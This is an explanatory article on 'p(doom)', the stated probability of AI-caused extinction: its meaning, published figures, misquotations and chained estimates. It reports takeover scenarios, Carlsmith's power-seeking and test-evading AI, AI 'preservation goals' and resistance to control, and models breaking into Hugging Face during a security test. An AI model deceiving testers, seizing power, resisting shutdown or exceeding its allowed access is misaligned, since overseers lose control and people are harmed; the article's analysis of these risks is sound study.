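# P(doom): stated probabilities of human extinction from AI, and how much of the risk comes from AI itself or from failures of human coordination

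## What a p(doom) figure states and where the term came from

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Published figures from researchers, company heads and commentators range from about zero to above 99%. Most of the worry is about systems more capable than today's, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the work humans can do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. People who are equally worried can disagree about the source of the danger. Some expect a developer to lose control of its own system. Others, most explicitly the computer scientist Andrew Critch, attribute more of the risk to companies, states and markets failing to act together.

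### Belief as a number

A p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers and cognitive scientists use such numbers to model states of opinion. A weather service can check its 10% forecasts by counting whether rain follows about one in ten of them, but no one can check a p(doom) figure this way because human extinctions cannot be counted.

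A person's choices between bets can reveal such a number. She might choose between winning £100 if it rains tomorrow and winning £100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If she picks the bag when it holds 40 red balls and the rain when it holds 20, her probability of rain is between 20% and 40%. If the number of red balls is then adjusted until she has no preference between the bets, that number is her probability as a percentage.

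Her probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. She would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. This is a simple example of the "Dutch book" argument, which Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* presents as one way of showing that reasonable beliefs should follow the laws of probability. The argument only rules out inconsistency, so one person at 1% and another at 90% can each have consistent beliefs.

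An ordinary bet on human extinction cannot reveal a person's probability for it, because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make a related point, that the betting account of probability is incomplete because bets cannot reveal a person's probabilities for unverifiable events. One solution is to compare two risks that carry the same loss. Suppose humanity must face either AI development as it will actually go until 2050, or a machine that draws one ball at random from 100 and kills everyone if the ball is black. If ten of the balls are black, someone who would rather face the machine has a p(doom) above 10%.

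That defines the number but provides no evidence for it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The economist Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has given his own figure, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he describes such estimates as "just making a wild guess".

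One reason to state a probability in numbers is that people mean different things by phrases like "probably not". The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends ranges over such phrases for this reason. It also advises against more precision than the speaker can back up. That advice seems right, and following it would turn many published figures into wide ranges.

### The four choices a figure depends on

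Two p(doom) figures are comparable only if the speakers specify an outcome, a deadline, a condition and an assumption about human countermeasures. Speakers often leave out at least one of these.

P(doom) figures are hard to compare mainly because they refer to different outcomes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses an unusually strict definition, counting only extinction by AI. The *List of p(doom) values* from the campaign group PauseAI uses a much broader one, which can include a nuclear war that AI causes, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or an AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. Two other outcomes fall between these definitions. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans against their will, and humans may or may not survive. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive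 but lose control of their future for good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as existential risks. It reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's people and still allow recovery.

A reader's comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of the misunderstanding that can result when people haven't agreed on what "doom" means. Alice says 90%, meaning disempowerment, while Bob says 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment improbable, when he actually thinks it is 95% likely and is willing to accept it in order to build AI.

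Deadlines vary just as much. King lists versions that cover the next 5 to 10 years and versions that cover the next 80 to 200, and mentions a podcaster who apparently means any time. A later deadline can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged. Deadlines also change when people repeat the figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". This moves the deadline six years earlier, which makes the same percentage a much more alarming claim.

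Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened, such as disaster given that someone builds AGI. If only AGI could cause the disaster, the two kinds of figure are linked by a multiplication:

P(disaster) = P(AGI) × P(disaster given AGI)

Someone who doubts that AGI will arrive can therefore consistently state a low overall figure and a high conditional one. The condition may also need to be specified. The LessWrong post separates the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. One reader objected that developers will be using other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the danger. Both risks are legitimate to ask about, but an estimate that assumes present techniques is not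 a forecast of what will happen.

Speakers most easily forget the assumptions they have made about countermeasures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, objects in the same post that a useful figure would be "action-conditional", meaning that it would give the risk under a particular course of action. Someone may think superintelligence is lethal by default and still state a low p(doom) because she expects governments to ban it. For example, according to a note on PauseAI's list beside the entry for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, the 60% chance he gives of avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause".

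Marta, an imaginary person, has one fixed set of beliefs. She gives AGI a one-in-eight chance of arriving by 2030 and an even chance by 2050. If it arrives, she expects governments and companies to make some effort to control it, and with that effort she puts the chance of disaster at 40%. With no effort, she would put it at 80%. She thinks a disaster would have a one-in-four chance of killing everyone; otherwise, humans would survive but be permanently disempowered. She thinks any disaster would follow AGI almost at once.

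| Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Countermeasures | Working | Marta's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2050 | None | As she expects | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2030 | None | As she expects | 0.125 × 0.4 | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2050 | None | As she expects | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| Extinction or disempowerment | 2050 | AGI arrives by 2050 | As she expects | 0.4 | 40% |
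| Extinction or disempowerment | 2050 | None | No effort | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |

Marta holds the same view throughout the table, but if she tells one interviewer 5% and another 40%, a newspaper could report that her fears have grown eightfold. Equal figures can also mislead. Her 40% given AGI is her estimate of the risk in the world she expects if AGI comes, while her 40% without countermeasures assumes a situation she does not expect.

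A p(doom) figure can also be ambiguous because a person's "inside view" may differ from her ultimate probability, a gap King mentions in passing. Marta's own reasoning might lead her to 40%. She might then notice that well-informed people disagree with her, allow for the chance that they are right, and settle on 20%. Some speakers report the number before that adjustment, and others report the number after it.

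### How the term spread

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one explanation. Many readers later credited the term to Yudkowsky, who dislikes it. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up AGI arrival dates at parties, and that they then began exchanging p(doom) figures instead.

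For years the term remained shorthand among the forum's members and some AI researchers. It became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, began to warn publicly about the technology. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as new slang in the tech world, citing a report in The New York Times.

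P(doom) reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" in support of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people inside AI laboratories can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside heard it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. The bet with the black balls supports the outsiders' reading, because a speaker who says 10% means that she would treat the danger like ten black balls in a hundred, however uncertain she feels. If she would not, she should give another number or a range.

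### Three routes to disaster

Yudkowsky also complains that people who give the same number may have very different pictures of how things work. The disasters they have in mind fall roughly into three groups, according to what goes wrong.

A technical failure occurs when a developer builds a powerful AI system but cannot control its aims or conduct. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a sufficiently capable system, the result may be loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop the system. In deliberate human use, a government, a company or a small group uses AI that follows its instructions to kill on a vast scale or to seize power. In a coordination failure, each party acts on its own incentives, and together they reach an outcome that nearly all of them would prefer to avoid.

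An example with two companies shows how that can happen. Each can develop its next system carefully, with long safety tests, or fast, without them. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each company considers each result, counting both profit and the risk of disaster.

| | Company B is careful | Company B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
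| **Company A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by being careful. This happens even though neither company is malicious or mistaken about its interests.

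Much depends on the scores. If A and B fear disaster so much that racing ahead of a careful rival is worth only 2.5, each will be careful as long as it trusts the other to be. The obstacle is then mistrust, and a credible promise or an inspection might remove it. With the original scores a promise is worth little, since each company gains by breaking it, and only something that changes the payoffs will help, such as a law with penalties. (Formal models of AI races are largely about which of these situations developers are in.)

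The programmer Ronacher (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said they wanted to pace too. Such statements are to be expected under either version of the table, because both companies prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 2 and lose nothing by saying so.

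A race of this kind does its damage before deployment, when developers cut safety work on a system that turns out to be dangerous. Coordination can also fail after deployment, even when the systems work much as their buyers wanted. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots take over almost all paid work and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans eventually starve. Nobody intends to kill them, but a landowner who kept farming would lose money without saving the food supply.

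The routes overlap, so it is hard to say how much of the risk belongs to each. Suppose a company skips its safety tests because a rival is close behind, and the system it releases decides to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman sort disasters by who, if anyone, intended to kill, so they would attribute this one to AI itself. Grey and Segerie would class it as misalignment, with the race as an "amplifier" that made it more likely. Someone who asks what would have prevented it could reasonably answer "an agreement between the two companies" and call it a coordination failure. All three would agree on the facts but assign different shares of p(doom) to coordination.

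## The figures prominent commentators have stated

The table below lists the best-known p(doom) figures, with any outcome and deadline attached to them. A dash means that the figure circulates without a stated outcome or deadline. The most useful collection for the years up to 2025 is *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of dated quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Later figures come mostly from interviews and posts on X.

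| Speaker | Date | Figure or wording | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Cited September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom" | 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022 | Close to 100% | AGI kills "literally everyone" | — |
| Andrew Critch | November 2024 | 85% | — | — |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80% | — | — |
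| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster who left OpenAI | April 2025 | 70–80% | — | — |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | September 2025 | 70% | — | — |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 50% | — | If superintelligence is built |
| Paul Christiano, pioneer of training AI from human feedback | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
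| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | Above 50% on his own view, 10–20% after weighing others' | Existential threat | — |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | — |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | — |
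| Elon Musk | Cited June 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys the world | — |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | "Big enough to take seriously" | — | — |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Cited September 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | — | — |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 2024 | 0% | — | — |

Only Hubinger and Christiano name both a definite outcome and a period, and Christiano's ten years in the 2023 figures start whenever someone builds AI "powerful enough to make human labor obsolete". The ranking is therefore much less informative than it looks. For example, Irving's 50% is five times Hubinger's 10%, but one person could consistently give both figures. If Irving means extinction, someone who agrees with him and sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence arrives early enough to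 cause it within the decade would put the risk of extinction in that decade at 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

At least 26 percentage points of Christiano's 46% estimate from 2023 are for futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, though headlines usually reduce his figures that year to a 50% chance of doom. In his latest warning, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He gave no percentage, so the warning can't be compared with the 2023 figures, but unlike them it has a calendar deadline. Two months earlier, on joining OpenAI's board, he had written that he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die.

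At the top of the table, small differences in the percentage represent enormous differences in belief. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, but he has stated figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%, which put the chance of avoiding disaster anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. No argument about an unprecedented technology seems able to support the highest figure, because the chance of an overlooked flaw in the reasoning is far greater than one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky's figure is less extreme than people sometimes report. Hinton once attributed "99.999" percent to him, which the If Anyone Builds It page corrects, calling it "an insane degree of confidence". AI Impacts, a research group that collects such estimates, records his 2022 position as a probability of about 1, and others put him above 95%.

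Taken literally, Andreessen's 0% is the strongest claim in the table, because no evidence could raise a probability of exactly zero. He presumably means something looser, and the usual source for the figure is a March 2024 New Yorker article rather than anything he wrote. By contrast, "above zero" excludes almost nothing. Lists record Altman's view that way, although his actual words, "big enough to take seriously", are more informative. Royle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also chose "not zero".

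LeCun is often listed at below 0.01%, alongside a remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Axios quotes a more recent remark that compares AI with nuclear war instead. Nuclear war is far likelier than an asteroid strike, so the recent remark leaves room for a higher figure and does not support "below 0.01%", though LeCun may not have changed his mind.

Some speakers give a range, as the LessWrong post recommends. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's range of "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" in 2023. When asked that year about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said "like 20 percent or something". Her answer isn't strictly a p(doom), because AI could kill her without killing everyone else.

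Many of these numbers are also old. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his figure had been around 20% two years earlier, so it had quadrupled. Without newer statements, nobody can tell whether the advances of 2025 and 2026 have changed his estimate or Bengio's.

### Hinton's two numbers

Some sources give Hinton's estimate as "more than 50 percent" and others as 10 to 20%, and both are accurate. Speaking to the AI evaluation group METR in June 2024, he put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments. He lowers his estimate to 10 to 20% to account for the opinions of others who think the risk is smaller.

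That is a large concession. Suppose the people he has in mind average 5% (an invented figure), and that he takes a weighted average of their view and his own. To get from 50% down to 15%, he has to give his own judgement a weight of only two-ninths:

2/9 × 50% + 7/9 × 5% = 15%

Hinton's 10 to 20% is the better guide to how he would bet. The figure above 50% is better for pooling the opinions of several experts, because the 10 to 20% already includes other experts' views and would count them twice. Writers tend to quote one figure without mentioning the other. The If Anyone Builds It website gives only the figure above 50%, while Axios gives only the lower range.

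He repeated the 10 to 20% on CNN in August 2026, with the caveat about guessing. He also called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, as Harford notes, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". PauseAI's entry for him also includes the remark "Kinda 50-50", but that was about whether the outcome for humanity would be good. Many bad outcomes fall short of extinction, so the remark can't simply replace the 10 to 20%.

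### Coxon, Hubinger and the reaction of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

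Coxon's argument was largely about coordination. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, rather than fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. This is the race from the two-company table, described by someone who had worked for both companies. His account is good evidence of what people inside them believe, but weaker evidence that they are right to keep working because stopping would hand the lead to somebody worse.

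Within a day Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own figure of more than 10%, but he did not explain how humans would die. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, but worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself.

Axios reported that many people took the post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had tried to prevent this reaction by writing "This is not a marketing stunt", as quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* The suspicion has some basis, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But telling investors that the company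 has no plan for the danger would be a strange way to sell shares, and Coxon was leaving the business. Hubinger's number was also not new or unusually high. Amodei, his chief executive, had said 25% a year earlier, although for a vaguer outcome.

Computer security specialists reacted differently. Coxon had told Wired that he spoke partly because OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents so far as mostly "security incidents" and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, saying that thousands of agents working together will eventually "figure out a way". Dinaburg declined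 to predict the future. His advice is useful for present systems, but Hubinger had already called the risk from those systems low, so it has little bearing on the 10% figure.

The figure changed as it spread. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or around 2030. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's ten-year figure with that earlier deadline and credits the result to Coxon, although the summary beneath it gives Hubinger's statement correctly. Shendruk's error over the same deadline probably has the same origin. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) mistakenly presents Hubinger as a former employee, although the statement attracted attention largely because it came from someone who still worked there.

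### Errors in the published lists

*P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrongly attributes an estimate of about 10% to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Fridman, the interviewer, said "my p(doom) is about 10%" before asking Pichai for his. Pichai gave no number, answering that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he had faith in humanity to rise to it. The post's material came from a search tool run over 392 podcast episodes, which would explain the error, since a search can find the right conversation without showing who was speaking.

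Even a correctly attributed quotation can mislead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) puts a "but" between Pichai's statement that he is "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" and his description of the underlying risk as "actually pretty high". In the transcript, the "but" comes after "pretty high" and introduces his faith in humanity, so the shortened quotation leaves out the reassurance he ended on. Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom is pretty high* reused the shortened version. The same article states that "multiple reports suggest" a 99.999999% probability that AI ends humanity, but that figure is one man's opinion, the top of Yampolskiy's range.

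The forum post also puts Kokotajlo's estimate at around 20%, but in 2023 he said that doom was 70% likely and that people below "say, 20%" were being "very unreasonable".

Musk's figure varies more subtly between reports. In 2025 Axios wrote that he had put the risk "as high as 20%". In September 2026 an Axios article gave his estimate as "around 20%", which turns the top of a range into a best guess. Shendruk lists him at 10 to 30%. He may have given different figures on different occasions, but readers can't tell from the lists.

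Online lists of these figures can also be wrong about dates and jobs. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, answered a question about extinction within a year of human-level AI with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. One popular online table dates his answer to May 2025, long after he had begun building the technology. PauseAI's list still places LeCun at Meta and Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, though both have left.

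Ranking is a separate problem, and PauseAI's list is the clearest case. For comparison, the group includes everyday dangers such as Russian roulette. One pull of the trigger has a one-in-six chance of killing the player, about 17%. Ten pulls come to about 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time:

1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.84

PauseAI's list places Amodei's estimate just above the risk of dying from one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and Musk's below it. The comparison makes the percentages vivid, but a roulette player is dead or alive within a second, whereas Amodei was talking about things going "really, really badly" at some unstated time. The list also includes the yearly risk of a shark attack, which is a risk to one person. PauseAI ranks the estimates even though it warns that speakers use different definitions and often give no deadline.

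Some compilers have done better. AI Impacts gives each estimate's date and exact outcome, which can reconcile numbers that seem to conflict. The philosopher Toby Ord has two entries for 2020: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive and stay in charge of its future if something more intelligent than humans appears this century. The two are consistent if he thought the chance of such a thing appearing was about even, since 0.5 × 20% = 10%. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* instead groups people by whether they think external controls on AI can suffice. It also marks those who lead or co-founded the companies building the most advanced systems, as an observation about "professional constraints" and not an accusation of dishonesty.

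Even carefully recorded figures come from a skewed selection of people. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that guests on AI safety podcasts, and people willing to use the term p(doom) at all, are more likely than others to hold high estimates. The post's author agreed and acknowledged that LeCun and other critics of the whole idea rarely appear on those shows. An average of published figures would therefore be a poor guide to the views of researchers in general, and estimating those views requires a survey.

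### Guesses, signals and publicity

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that there is no agreed method for calculating it, and that a method wouldn't help because there are no data to put into it. Combining many people's estimates only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She thinks the speaker's reputation persuades people. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

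Hinton would apparently accept much of this. But if there is no good evidence for any number, that counts against a reassuringly low 0.01% as much as against 10%. A government deciding whether to restrict AI must still act on some view of the risk. Shendruk's stronger point is that people are used to percentages that come from measurements, so they give a p(doom) figure some of the same authority. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2008 when he wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers," a sentence quoted by a commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

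Other critics focus on how people use the figures. A commenter under the same post complains that people with a high p(doom) dismiss those with a low one, and vice versa, so that the number signals which group a person belongs to. Soares and Yudkowsky's site compares exchanging these figures to swapping baseball cards, and adds that anyone paying attention would treat even a 5% chance of killing everybody as grounds for extreme alarm. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the usual motives for making predictions. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who advertised his successes heavily. Harford also worries that attention to AI distracts from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. These criticisms give good reason to distrust a figure mentioned casually at a party, but less reason to distrust one from someone like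 Hubinger, whose figure embarrassed his employer.

Soares and Yudkowsky also call a single probability "defeatist" because it hides whether the speaker thinks the world *can't* prevent the catastrophe or *won't*. If most pessimists mean "won't" but their listeners hear "can't", people may give up on preventing a disaster they could have avoided. Pichai, by contrast, told Fridman that a high p(doom) would bring humanity together to reduce the risk, which therefore has a "self-modulating aspect". Neither side offers evidence about how people respond, but both views imply that publishing the figure may change the risk it is supposed to estimate.

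Yudkowsky would rather people asked each other what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would reveal how they think the disaster happens. Commenters objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means, and that several measures might work together when none would be enough alone. One of them argued that it is reasonable to ask for the probability of AI takeover, as long as people keep it separate from the probability of extinction. Separating the two seems the better solution. The policy question is also worth asking, but the answers don't show how likely disaster is if governments adopt no such policy.

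The main argument for stating numbers is that vague warnings are even harder to examine. Harford himself cites Tetlock's observation that experts who forecast vaguely are rarely held to account. Suppose everyone is still alive in September 2036. Hubinger, at 10%, will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and a sceptic at 0.1% will have given it 99.9%. The sceptic's probability is only 1.1 times Hubinger's, so it would be unfair to say that events had refuted Hubinger. Someone who had said 95% for the same decade would have given survival a 5% chance. The sceptic's probability is 20 times that, so survival would be much stronger evidence against the 95% forecast.

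Nobody can do this calculation for Christiano's more cautious wording, a "high risk" of takeover within three years, so his listeners could not tell how wrong he had been if no takeover occurred. Reaching November 2029 without one would favour the same sceptic by a factor of about 1.25 if Christiano meant 20%, but by a factor of 5 if he meant 80%.

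## Figures calculated from a chain of steps

Shendruk is right that there is no agreed method for calculating a p(doom), but several people have published their working. Most of them list steps that must all happen before disaster does. They estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

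This method uses the same multiplication that links a p(doom) given AGI to an overall p(doom), but with more steps. It is appealing because someone with no idea how likely extinction is may still have a view on a smaller question, such as whether companies would release a system they do not fully understand. The multiplication rule is uncontroversial, but the inputs are judgements, so the result is also a judgement.

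### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humans by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

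| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
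| 5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first step comes from his forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He gives a 20% chance that the second step is false, because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning like an agent.

He also doubts step 3. He expects that a system that behaves well in every possible situation will be very hard to build, but a developer only needs one that behaves well in the situations it will meet. Ordinary testing should also reveal many problems before release, unless the system hides them. He considers such deception possible but "a fairly specific behavior", which depends on the system caring about being released and on nobody noticing the deception.

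At step 4 he expects smaller accidents to come first, and people may respond to them in time. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, and thinks the less responsible developers would go ahead and pressure the rest to follow. At step 5 he points out that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control. He admits he has not thought much about step 6.

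The 5% is out of date even as a record of Carlsmith's own opinion. In a note of May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Faster AI progress can't account for all of that increase, because even certainty about the first two steps would leave the product just short of 10%:

1 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%

So he must also have become more worried about a later step, or have given some weight to disasters outside the chain. The figure on the report is still "more than 10%". Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025.

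### Bengio's 20% and a blogger's 2.6%

Bengio's "around 20%" from July 2023 rests on a shorter chain. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level capabilities within a decade. He thought it more than 50% likely that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and he put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent". With exactly 50% at every step the product is only 12.5%. To reach 20% the middle step has to be 80%:

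0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%

"More than 50%" allows for that, though Bengio may also have added something for AI that takes more than a decade to arrive. His middle step includes people using AI as a weapon, which Carlsmith leaves out, so the two totals cover different disasters. Fortune reports Bengio's more recent concern that races between companies may produce machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

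The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives a much lower figure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists five things that could prevent a misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the ones above it have failed.

| What could prevent the disaster | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Product of failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
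| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Roughly present training methods turn out to be enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Humans shut the AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Most of the argument is about the second row. People currently train models by rewarding behaviour they like. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to training a rat with food and shocks, and expects it to produce a friendly system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution "trained" humans to have children, but humans still invented contraception. Bentham's Bulldog answers that evolution had no goal of making people care about reproduction in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas developers can deliberately train models to behave well in many different circumstances.

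He also notes that models' written reasoning had never contained a serious plan to take over the world. That was a fair point about the models of the time, but it is less reassuring since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents did real damage in that incident that their developer had not wanted, though they were not attempting a takeover.

Conceding the whole of this row to Yudkowsky and Soares would raise his total only to 8.6%:

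0.9 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 8.6%

A reader would also have to give up hope in alignment research and in a shutdown to approach their near-certainty. A chain is most useful here because it breaks the gap between 2.6% and nearly 100% into smaller disagreements that people can argue about separately.

Besides the 2.6%, the blogger gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting 2.6% as his total p(doom) therefore omits about three-quarters of the risk he sees.

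### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive, which they call "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would get it there. In the other two, extremely powerful systems exist, but humanity survives because their goals keep them from destroying it (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

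They then give reasons to doubt each story:

- A technical plateau might not hold if AI systems can improve their successors, and millions of AIs of merely human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.
- A ban would need worldwide agreement, although each party would gain by carrying on.
- Alignment has to overcome conflicts over scarce resources, as well as the AI systems' objection to humans' plans to control them.
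- Oversight depends on fallible things, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.

Their calculations for imaginary people show how the doubts combine.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
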